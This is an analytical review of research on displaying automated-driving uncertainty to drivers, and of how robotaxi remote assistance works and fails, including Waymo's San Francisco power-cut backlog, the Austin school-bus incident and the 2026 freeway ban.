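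Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a simpler display, a schematic face with an uncertain expression that appeared on the dashboard when the situation was unclear. Some drivers had the symbol and others did not, and everyone drove with both a reliable and an unreliable version of the automation while doing other tasks. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision, which is the time left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction. They were also more aware of the situation and knew more about the car's fallibility. But they trusted the car more than the other drivers did, the opposite of the result in the snow.

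Kunze and colleagues wanted a display with several levels that people could tell apart more easily than facial expressions. They chose a stylised heartbeat with a number beside it, reasoning that a person's heart beats faster under stress. The heartbeat ran at 50 beats a minute in clear weather and rose through 80 and 110 to 140 in thick fog. Whenever the rate went up, the screen turned red for half a second.

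Thirty-four people took part, half of them with the heartbeat. They practised for 30 to 40 minutes, including emergency manoeuvres, then spent 20 minutes in a simulated level 3 car on a British motorway, looking for target shapes on a tablet. The car drove at a constant 70 miles an hour while the fog came and went. Near the end, in the thickest fog, it sent a takeover request 7 seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle, while another car was passing on the right.

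| Measure | Without heartbeat | With heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the traffic during a surprise pause | 49% | 68% |
| First steering or pedal input after the request | 2.4 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| Smallest time to collision | 1.6 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| Effort, from 1 to 7 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in time to first input. Both groups touched the controls about equally soon, but the drivers shown the heartbeat kept a larger margin and swerved less, which supports Feng's point about readiness. Workload increased less broadly than the paper's summary suggests. Only effort rose significantly among the six workload scales, and frustration was almost identical in the two groups. The drivers' own heart rates did not follow the one on the screen.

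Several features of the experiment favoured the display. The displayed heart rate was set directly by the simulated visibility, so it was never wrong about the fog, and the only failure came when the heart rate was at its maximum. A detector that missed some fog, or raised the heart rate in harmless conditions, might have helped much less. Every participant also met the fog levels in the same order, with the worst last.

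The takeover was also harsher than is intended under Regulation 157. At 70 miles an hour, a car 7 seconds from a stopped vehicle is about 220 metres away, and braking at 4 metres per second squared would stop it in about 120. A car that had detected the obstacle could have stopped by itself, but the simulated car relied on the driver to respond. Visibility was about 91 metres, which the car covered in 3 seconds, so drivers could not see why they had to act until some time after the request. A well-designed car would have slowed down or requested a takeover before entering such fog. The results therefore apply more to hidden failures than to ordinary takeover requests.

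### Why trust fell with the gauge and rose with the face

Average trust ratings can rise or fall when people's trust becomes better calibrated. Suppose a car handles 95% of situations in clear weather but only 50% in snow. Drivers without an uncertainty display can't tell the difference and rate their trust at 70 out of 100 in both conditions. Drivers with a good display rate their trust at 95 in clear weather and 50 in snow.

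| Trip | Average trust without display | Average trust with display |
|---|---|---|
| 80% clear weather, 20% snow | 70 | 86 |
| 20% clear weather, 80% snow | 70 | 59 |

The display improves trust equally in both trips. The average rises in one and falls in the other only because the weather differs.

The two experiments from 2013 fit this pattern. In Helldin's study, a gauge stayed on while the car drove through snow, constantly reminding drivers of the car's limits. In Beller's, the face appeared only in unclear situations, so its absence could reassure drivers the rest of the time. A car that warns of its limits is also more useful than an identical car that doesn't, and it is reasonable to trust the car and its warning together more, even if the car drives no better.

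In the heartbeat experiment, participants rated their trust in the car as a percentage throughout the drive. Trust rose and fell with visibility among drivers who had the heartbeat display, but hardly changed among those without it, although they could see the fog too. If the four visibility levels are numbered from 1 to 4, as the paper's results suggest, its statistical model estimates that trust was about 33 points lower with the heartbeat than without it in the thickest fog, and about 13 points higher in clear weather. Kunze and colleagues did not find the clear-weather difference significant. A study that asked about trust only in fog would have reported that the display lowers it.

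A rise or fall in trust does not prove that the trust is well calibrated. Human-like features can raise trust on their own, and Kunze and colleagues cite research suggesting that this happens only when people easily recognise the feature, as they do a face. Some of the extra trust in Beller's car may have come from the face itself rather than from what it told drivers. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to show the face at random times, as Conlon and colleagues did with their robot's confidence reports. If trust still rose, the face would be raising it without giving drivers a good reason to trust the car more.

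Drivers' behavior is stronger evidence than their ratings. People with the gauge took over faster, and people with the face had more time before a collision. In both studies, the display group was better prepared for failure, whether its trust had risen or fallen.

### Who watches the road?

The heartbeat display led drivers to watch the road more before the takeover request. In the last 40 seconds before the takeover, when the heartbeat was fastest, drivers who could see it increased the share of their time spent looking at the road by 22 percentage points compared with the previous 40 seconds, and looked less at the tablet. In effect, they supervised a level 3 car as if it were a level 2 car while the display showed high uncertainty.

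That was wise in thick fog, but it blurs the division of responsibility. Suppose the heartbeat speeds up, the driver goes on reading, and the car crashes without having sent a takeover request. By the definition of level 3, the car was still doing all the driving, but the carmaker could argue that the display had warned the driver. A pulsing number doesn't indicate what the driver should do or what the car will do. Feng notes that "please look ahead" and "you can continue reading" imply different duties for the person and different actions by the car.

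A carmaker could resolve this by attaching a definite instruction to each uncertainty level. The display could ask the driver to put the tablet away when the car expects a takeover request within a few minutes. Another option is to send the takeover request as soon as uncertainty gets high, which keeps the driver's duties clear but interrupts the driver more often. Or the car could switch to level 2 automation and tell the driver to watch the road. All three options turn a continuous estimate back into an alert, so the carmaker must again choose a threshold.

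### Moving the signal out of the dashboard

The heartbeat's main drawback was the attention it required. Kunze and colleagues found that drivers spent about 12% of their time looking at the display before the takeover request. They solved fewer search tasks than the other group even in clear weather, when the heartbeat was at its slowest. In interviews, they particularly disliked having to keep checking it, even though a red flash marked each increase. The researchers doubt that people would keep checking it for long, especially in a car that was driving safely. They cite earlier work in which people who monitored such a display for a long time began to miss changes in it.

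In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, Kunze (2019) treats the dashboard experiment as the first step towards a display that improves both safety and comfort. The next design replaced the dashboard display with a light strip and a vibrating seat. Colley and colleagues say this was meant to reduce workload and let drivers keep their eyes on the road.

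A seat can't show the difference between 80 and 110 as clearly as a number can, but a driver absorbed in a tablet may need to know only that conditions have worsened.

### Showing where the car expects others to go

A gauge or heartbeat display gives one figure for the whole drive. Colley and colleagues at Ulm University instead tested displays that show uncertainty about the paths of the car and the vehicles around it. They drew each predicted path on the road as it would appear through the windscreen.

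Their first experiment compared 12 designs with a plain video online. Each design used one of three shapes (a line, two lines or a cone), with or without colour that changed from blue to red, and with or without lines that faded out. Each of the 280 American participants watched one two-minute video of a simulated drive through a city and then answered questions. No design differed significantly from the plain video in trust, perceived safety, workload or situation awareness.

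The paper's summary nevertheless says that colour conveys uncertainty best. That conclusion rests mainly on earlier research and on some interactions between the features. People understood the car's behaviour slightly less well when the lines faded, so the researchers dropped fading and kept the coloured line. Colour was a reasonable choice, but this experiment gives little evidence for it.

In the second experiment, 238 people watched nearly seven minutes of film from real roads. Some saw the car's own planned path, some saw the predicted paths of other vehicles, some saw both and some saw neither. Real prediction software had calculated the paths. People who saw the car's own path trusted the car more (3.7 against 3.4 on a five-point scale). People who saw the predictions for other vehicles rated the car's steering higher (5.9 against 5.5 out of 7), as well as its braking and accelerating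 (5.7 against 5.2).

Those higher marks are a reason for concern, because the coloured lines made people rate the steering more highly although everyone watched the same drive. The researchers had driven the test vehicle by hand to free computing power for the recording. The prediction software had a miss rate of 63% on a public benchmark, and the display showed only the most probable of the six paths it calculated for each vehicle. Yet several participants wrote that they were astonished at how good the predictions were.

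The display may therefore have raised trust by showing that the car was monitoring its surroundings, with little effect on whether people trusted it at the right moments. One participant did respond to the uncertainty, writing that the colours on the car's planned path raised doubts about whether it could drive. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that testing calibration would require comparing different levels of ability, which neither experiment did.

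In their comments, participants also asked about the car's operating domain, which the coloured path doesn't show. They asked what would happen if ice covered the cameras, and whether the car would understand a police officer directing traffic.

### Trust after takeovers and malfunctions

Other researchers at Ulm ran two simulator experiments to track how trust changes when a car hands over control or malfunctions. Participants played a game on a tablet while the car overtook other vehicles on a motorway, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 between manoeuvres. In a malfunction, the car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped automatically at the side of the road. Before the drive in the second experiment, some participants learned that large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and practised an automatic stop.

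| Event | Trust before | Just after | Later in the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover request (31 people) | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Second takeover request (same people) | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Malfunction, first experiment (16 people) | 5.7 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Malfunction, second experiment, no explanation (11 people) | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Malfunction, second experiment, explanation beforehand (12 people) | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 |

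Trust fell after a malfunction but had recovered by the next overtaking manoeuvre. When drivers were given an explanation beforehand, trust did not fall significantly after the malfunction, and the explanation did not significantly reduce trust at the start. After the second takeover request, trust kept falling, whether or not the driver had also experienced a malfunction. The reason is unclear from the experiment, but the drive was nearly over by then, so trust may have had no time to recover.

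It is hard to say whether the participants' quick recovery of trust was justified. The car stopped once on a 23-mile route. At that rate, someone who drove 10,000 miles a year would end up at the roadside more than 400 times. But one stop is weak evidence of the usual rate, and the participants could have reasoned that they had been unlucky. If their trust was misplaced, nothing in the experiment would have corrected it.

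The explanation may have worked by giving drivers a specific cause, so they could keep trusting the car on an empty road but trust it less beside a white lorry. Or it may have given them an excuse for the failure, so they did not lower their trust anywhere. Researchers could use an uncertainty display to tell which happened. If drivers put down the tablet when the display showed doubt about a white lorry ahead, the explanation would have made their trust more specific.

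### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments examine more closely how drivers' attitudes affect their decisions to use the automation. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, had 16 people drive a simulated level 3 car through a city with construction zones. Once the automation became available, participants could switch it on and off. The simulation paused at some junctions so that they could rate their trust, the risk of an accident and their workload.

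The researchers described each person with a short set of equations. Trust, for example, changes from one second to the next according to

T(k + 1) = a T(k) + b d(k) + c,

where k counts seconds, d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere, and a, b and c differ between people. Risk and workload have equations of the same form. The model assumes that a person uses the automation when trust is above a personal threshold, perceived risk is below one, or workload is above one.

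In an invented example, two drivers differ only in a, which sets how slowly their trust changes. Both trust the car at 0.8 on an ordinary road, and their trust would settle at 0.5 in an endless construction zone. Both switch the automation off when trust drops below 0.6, and perceived risk and workload never stop them from doing so. Trust takes about 54 seconds to fall that far for the driver with a = 0.98 and about 11 seconds for the driver with a = 0.90. The first driver could pass through a short construction zone without taking over, while the second would take over almost every time.

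For most participants, trust, perceived risk or both explained when they used the automation. Workload mattered for only one person, probably because nobody had another task to do. The simulated car could complete the whole route without an error, though participants didn't know this, so anyone who took over in a construction zone did so needlessly. A display could be added to the equations as another input, but Jeevanandam and Jain did not test one. Testing one could show whether a display speeds up the slow drivers or only makes the fast ones take over more often. The model is useful for such an experiment, but it is based on 16 people aged 19 to 31 and provides little evidence about drivers in general.

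Also in 2025, Jansen, Colley and colleagues studied repeated exposure to uncertainty displays. Fifty people watched films of real drives every morning and evening for three days, with displays of the car's uncertainty about pedestrians and other vehicles. This schedule is closer to commuting than a single laboratory session is, but the participants could not take over the driving.

Feng describes a 2026 test-track study by Cockram and colleagues in which people in a moving car with conditional automation (level 3) talked to an assistant based on a language model. The conversation changed how sleepy they felt and how engaged they looked, but the reported analysis does not show whether it improved takeovers. Feng also cites work from 2021 in which people rated one way of presenting a takeover request more highly but did not understand the situation any better, so drivers may feel more ready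 to take over without being more ready.

### From the simulator to months of ordinary driving

Simulators are good for comparing designs. Colley and colleagues cite a study that tested people at a monitor, in a simulator and in a real vehicle, and found most but not all of the effects with the monitor alone. Although the study concerned passengers' experience at a crossing rather than takeovers, its results make it plausible that a display that clearly helps in a simulator will also help to some degree on the road.

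Drivers in real traffic also respond to takeover requests in a sequence of actions, according to observations by Pipkorn and colleagues (2023) that Feng cites. The exact times measured in simulators are less likely to carry over to the road, because participants know that a takeover is probably coming and that a crash won't hurt them, and many have just practised a takeover.

The largest difference between the simulator and real driving is that failures are much rarer on the road. Kunze and colleagues included only one failure because several would have been unrealistic, and they accept that even one in 20 minutes is too many. Suppose a commuter uses a level 3 car for 250 hours a year and the heartbeat runs fast for 2% of that time, in 30 spells of 10 minutes. If 1 spell in 300 ends in an urgent takeover, the commuter will see one every ten years. People in the simulator had every reason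 to heed a fast heartbeat, since they saw the display only on a short drive in a study about failures. After five years and 150 spells without an urgent takeover, the commuter has good reason to ignore it.

Drivers would therefore make the extra effort of using the display on every drive but benefit from a safer takeover only once in a decade, and only if they were still looking at the display by then. They might also get used to the display and find it less tiring, or learn to use it for ordinary choices such as whether to start a long email. Hour-long experiments cannot show which of these happens.

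Software updates make the problem harder. A driver may spend a year learning that the car copes well when the heartbeat reaches 110, and then an update changes the car's ability in fog or how it calculates the number. Feng recommends that long-term studies include such updates and check whether drivers notice that the car's limits have changed.

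## Remote operators who answer vehicles' requests for help

When a level 4 taxi's software is uncertain, it can send a question to a remote assistant. This request is a very narrow uncertainty display, limited to one question about one scene. The assistant was not following the trip and has a few seconds to answer.

Much of the public detail about this work dates from 2026. In February, US senator Edward Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about remote assistance, and his office later published their replies.

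### From the car's doubt to the person's answer

The companies differ in what triggers a request. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gives the example of an unusual road closure. Motional's cars may send a request when they meet odd traffic controls at a pick-up point. At May Mobility, the assistant approves or suggests manoeuvres that may take the car outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Waymo, a robotaxi company, described a looser trigger in its letter. Its cars send a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if the software could confidently proceed.

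The exchange then has four steps:

1. *Matching.* Waymo's system passes the request to a free assistant who holds a certificate for that kind of question. The simplest tasks are checks on whether the cabin is empty or clean, and harder ones include suggesting a path round an obstacle.
2. *Viewing.* Motional's assistants see the car's outside cameras and sensors but not its cabin. The car also sends some context and a proposed plan.
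3. *Answering.* The assistant answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another. For example, a Motional assistant might propose two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area.
4. *Checking.* The car's software compares the advice with what its sensors detect, and can reject, adjust or delay it. In one case that Waymo describes, a car put off following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

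The assistant then returns to a pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car. Robots that ask a person to choose between several options work similarly, but here one person serves many machines.

The car's behaviour while it waits matters as much as the answer. Motional's cars usually stop first or move very slowly. Waymo's cars keep making their own driving decisions, and the company told Markey that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant replies. If nobody answers an Aurora truck, it should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

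All seven companies claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Tesla gives its assistants the most power, letting them drive the car themselves as a last resort. They can take over at 2 mph or less and go no faster than 10 mph. Waymo's staff have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but they had never used it outside training.

Remote assistance is too slow to prevent collisions, and Waymo doesn't intend it for that purpose. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica. The car braked by itself from 17 mph, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). A remote assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries.

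### Delays and undisclosed numbers

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way signal delay of about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Around half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, treats the longer delay as a safety risk. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous, but notes that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

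The extra 100 milliseconds is probably a minor part of the problem. A car at 30 mph travels about 1.3 metres in that time, but 107 metres in the 8 seconds an assistant might take to look at the scene and reply. The assistant's response time is therefore the main reason an answer may be out of date, for both domestic and foreign staff.

None of the companies disclosed how often its cars request help. May Mobility argued that the figures could mislead because companies have no common way of counting. Waymo called the raw number immaterial because it includes questions that the car then resolves alone. Motional instead reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. This breakdown shows which problems its cars now handle better, but the total number of interactions could still have risen.

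Markey's office replies that the public cannot judge how autonomous the cars are without the numbers. Waymo is right that a raw count would mix routine double-checks with cases where the car was stuck. But Markey also asked what share of sessions changed the car's driving plan, which would separate the two, and no company gave that figure either.

Waymo's staffing gives a rough upper limit on how often its remote assistants answer requests from its cars. In February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That is about 11,760 hours of work a week. If every answer took 30 seconds and nobody paused, they could answer about 1.4 million requests a week. Waymo's cars were making over 400,000 trips and driving over 4 million miles a week, so the limit is about 3.5 answers a trip, or one every 3 miles. The true rate must be well below that, because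 the 70 include specialists who deal with collisions and the police, and because cars would have to wait if the assistants had no idle time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation before crossing, and the outage caused a spike in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed replies, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service and told the fleet to pull over, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

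Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they had worked in smaller outages. Each request was reasonable, but hundreds of cars sent one at the same time for the same reason. Waymo staffs its centres according to forecasts by city, time of day and expected trips, and forecasts based on ordinary days don't allow for a single event that makes a whole fleet request help.

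Before the outage, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, had wondered what Waymo's cars do while they wait for help. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* notes that cars appeared to have stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. If a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Smith writes, it is arguably better described as level 3 than level 4, since a level 4 car should bring itself to a safe state without help.

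Before Waymo published its account, Smith also guessed at the cause. The phone networks might have failed, the cars might have rejected all their assistants' suggestions, or the system for sorting and assigning requests might have been poor. Waymo's account of a backlog best fits the last guess, though it leaves out how the system ranked requests.

### How a queue forms

A pool of remote assistants can quickly fall behind. In a hypothetical city that has lost its traffic lights, 70 assistants serve 1,000 cars and take 30 seconds to answer each request. Together they can answer 8,400 requests an hour, so they fall behind if the cars average more than 8.4 requests an hour each.

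| Requests per car per hour | Requests in total | Assistants busy | Unanswered after one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 17 | 0 |
| 6 | 6,000 | 50 | 0 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 67 | 0 |
| 9 | 9,000 | all 70 | 600 |

The pool of operators can keep up with 8 requests, though random bunching would still cause some waiting. With 9, it falls 600 requests further behind every hour, and after the first hour a new request waits more than 4 minutes for an answer that takes 30 seconds.

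The figures in the last row hold only if cars keep sending requests at the same rate while they wait. In practice, a stopped car doesn't reach the next dark traffic signal, so it sends no new requests. If each car instead drives for 400 seconds (the pace of 9 requests an hour) and then stops until it gets an answer, the assistants can just keep up, with about 70 cars stationary at any moment. But if cars send a request after every 3 minutes of driving, only about 420 of the 1,000 are moving at any time. The other 580 are stopped in the street, most of them waiting nearly 4 minutes for someone to look at their request.

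The queue therefore limits itself, but only by keeping cars stopped, and stopped cars cause more problems. Smith saw pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A blocked car may need help too, and an assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may free the car at the back before the one at the front.

Designers can attack the queue in several ways:

- *Raise the threshold for asking.* Waymo chose this. It said it was giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark signals more decisively. Fewer requests also means fewer chances for a person to catch a mistake.
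- *Rank the requests.* A car that blocks a tram line or a fire station should go ahead of one parked at the kerb.
- *Share the answers.* If ten cars reach the same dark signal within a few minutes, one confirmation could serve all ten, and 9,000 requests would shrink to 900. A wrong answer would then mislead ten cars as well.
- *Make waiting harmless.* A car that sends its question early and pulls over while it waits can tolerate a slow reply.

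The last of these is the most robust because it doesn't depend on predicting the size of the next emergency, but it is difficult in a dense city, where a car at a junction may have nowhere to pull over.

### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it was driving east along a street in Austin, Texas. A school bus coming the other way had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms (folding signs that tell traffic to halt) extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. This account comes from the preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

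The car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went past. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The driver behind followed. The weather was clear and dry, and there was no crash.

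The software correctly stopped, detected its own uncertainty and referred the question to a person, who gave the wrong answer. Markey's office wondered whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or received outdated images over a slow connection, but neither explanation fits well. The staff without US licences were overseas, while this assistant was in Michigan. Waymo's typical delay is also shorter there than overseas, and both the car and the bus were standing still.

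The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant answered "No". The assistant may have had a poor view of the bus or pressed the wrong button. Four drivers had already gone past, which could have made it look as though the bus was not loading. Habit is another possibility, since an assistant who spends a shift confirming that the car can go ahead has little reason to expect an exception.

### What the question left out

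The prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" was ambiguous.

| What "No" might mean | What the car should do |
|---|---|
| It is some other vehicle | Treat it as ordinary traffic |
| It is a school bus with its signals off | Pass slowly, and stop if the lights come on |
| No signals are visible in this picture | Stay, and send a better picture |
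| The signals were off when I looked | Check again before moving |

The prompt also left out what the car would do with the answer. A person asked "is this a school bus with active signals?" may treat it as a labelling task, like sorting photographs. "Should the car stay stopped for this bus?" would have made the stakes clear. The prompt also omitted why the car was unsure. If a lorry was hiding one stop arm, the assistant needed to know which part of the picture to examine.

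A better request might ask two separate questions, offer "can't tell" as an answer to each, and add the car's own estimate, such as "red lights detected, 90%". However, an assistant who sees the estimate may simply agree with it, and the point of asking a person is to get a second opinion. The system could instead collect the assistant's answer first and show the car's estimate only if the two disagree. Most of the studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis used this order to measure reliance on advice.

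### When the answer contradicts the sensors

Waymo told Markey that its software remains in control and can refuse unsafe suggestions. One likely reason this car accepted the answer is that the software is best at rejecting suggestions when it clearly detects a danger, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. The road past the bus was open, so a check for collisions would have found nothing wrong. And because a car requests help when its software is too uncertain to decide, it lacks sufficient grounds to overrule the reply.

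A car could still weigh an assistant's answer against its own evidence. Suppose assistants wrongly answer "No" in 2% of cases where a bus has active signals, and rightly answer "No" in 98% of cases where it doesn't. Bayes' theorem can then combine these rates with the car's earlier estimate to give the chance that the signals are active after a "No".

| Car's own estimate that signals are active | After one "No" | After a second, independent "No" |
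|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 30% | 0.9% | 0.02% |

If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever the chance of active signals is above about 1%. A single "No" from an assistant who is right 98% of the time is enough for the car to pass if its initial estimate was 30%, but if it was 50% or 90%, the car should keep waiting and get a second opinion. The second assistant should see a different camera view or a later image, because two people's answers are not independent if they look at the same blurred picture.

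The car can therefore follow a remote operator's advice to be more careful immediately, since a mistake would only cause a delay. It should follow advice to be less careful only when its own sensor data no longer conflicts with it. For a school bus, the added delay is small because a bus that is loading soon moves on, which removes the uncertainty.

The same rule would have made things worse in San Francisco, where second opinions would have doubled a queue that was already too long and the dark traffic signals were not about to come back on. Designers therefore need a rule for each type of question, based on how bad a wrong "go" would be and whether the doubt will clear up by itself.

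### Findings since January

Waymo had already recalled its software over how its cars behaved around school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo told NHTSA that every affected car had the new software by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin request.

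On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that fix was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. That doesn't prove the fix made things worse, since the number depends on how long and how far the cars drove before and after it. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

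Investigators have described an assistant's part in only one of these incidents, the one in Austin. If many of the others began with a wrong answer from an assistant, better software for recognising buses would not be enough. Better assistants would not help if, in most cases, the cars' software made errors without registering uncertainty and so sent no request. The NTSB's inquiry is expected to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so its conclusions should come in early 2027.

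### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction sites, recalled about 3,800 vehicles and resumed them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* (2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

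The patrol was carrying out a traffic break, in which officers weave across all the lanes with their lights on to slow everyone behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down anyway.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 19 November it filed two more recalls (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic, and followed a collision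 in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and the officer was then briefly hidden from view.

None of these accounts mentions a request for remote assistance, and the earlier recall suggests a reason. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a defect that might cause a car to enter a freeway construction zone at speed, either because it put avoiding other hazards first or because it failed to recognise the zone. A car that fails to recognise the zone has no uncertainty to signal. The runway classifier that was nearly certain the snow was a dry runway had the same problem, and improving the question, the queue or the assistant would not fix it.

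High speed also limits what remote operators can do. At 65 mph, a car travels about 290 metres during a 10-second exchange, so it may reach a closure before the answer arrives. It would have to slow down first, but an unexpectedly slow car on a freeway is also a hazard. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that, before it reopens the freeways, California wants proof that the cars themselves can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

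### One operator and several ships

If a machine doesn't detect that it needs help, a person has to notice. Research on crewless ships offers a comparison. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of these ships and describes two roles for supervisors on shore. A passive operator stands by until the system explicitly requests help, much like a Waymo assistant. A backup operator keeps assessing the incoming navigational information and decides whether to take over.

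A backup operator could notice a ship heading for a sandbank even when its system signals no doubt. But someone who watches six ships can give each one only ten minutes an hour, and has to stay alert through long uneventful stretches, which Bainbridge's evidence suggests people do badly. Slower traffic helps, since a ship far from land usually leaves the operator more time to respond than a car does.

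When ships share an operator, their requests may again have to wait in a queue. Suppose each of six ships needs the operator's full attention for 5 minutes in every hour, at random moments. When one ship sends a request, there is about a 35% chance that at least one of the other five also needs attention. If a storm reaches all six together, the chance is close to 100%, and the operator faces many requests at once, as Waymo's staff did during the power cut.

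Shore operators may also have to take direct control, which a Waymo assistant cannot do. They then need to understand the ship's position, speed and surroundings, and the review finds that unsafe human actions are concentrated around such handovers and emergencies. Zhang and colleagues propose displays that estimate how busy the operator is and adjust the amount of explanation. For a single request, the equivalent would be a short summary of the last few minutes, because an operator who has just switched from another ship did not see them.

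### Rules for remote assistance

Senator Markey's office found in March 2026 that no federal standards governed remote assistance in the United States. Aurora told the senator that it had led work on a voluntary 2023 industry best practice covering what assistants may do, how to train them and how they should respond to a request.

On 31 March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was preparing a bill to regulate where assistants work, how long the signal may take, what qualifications they need and what companies must report. He also urged NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices.

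The first three of those standards would probably have changed nothing in Austin, where the assistant was in Michigan and the car was stationary. Reporting could do more, because if companies had to publish how many requests their cars send, how long the cars wait, how often the answer changes the plan and how often the answer is wrong, regulators could see a growing queue or a confusing question before it led to an accident. Rules could also set a minimum for what a car does while it waits. Smith says he has sought a similar change for four years in the industry's definition of a safe stopped state.
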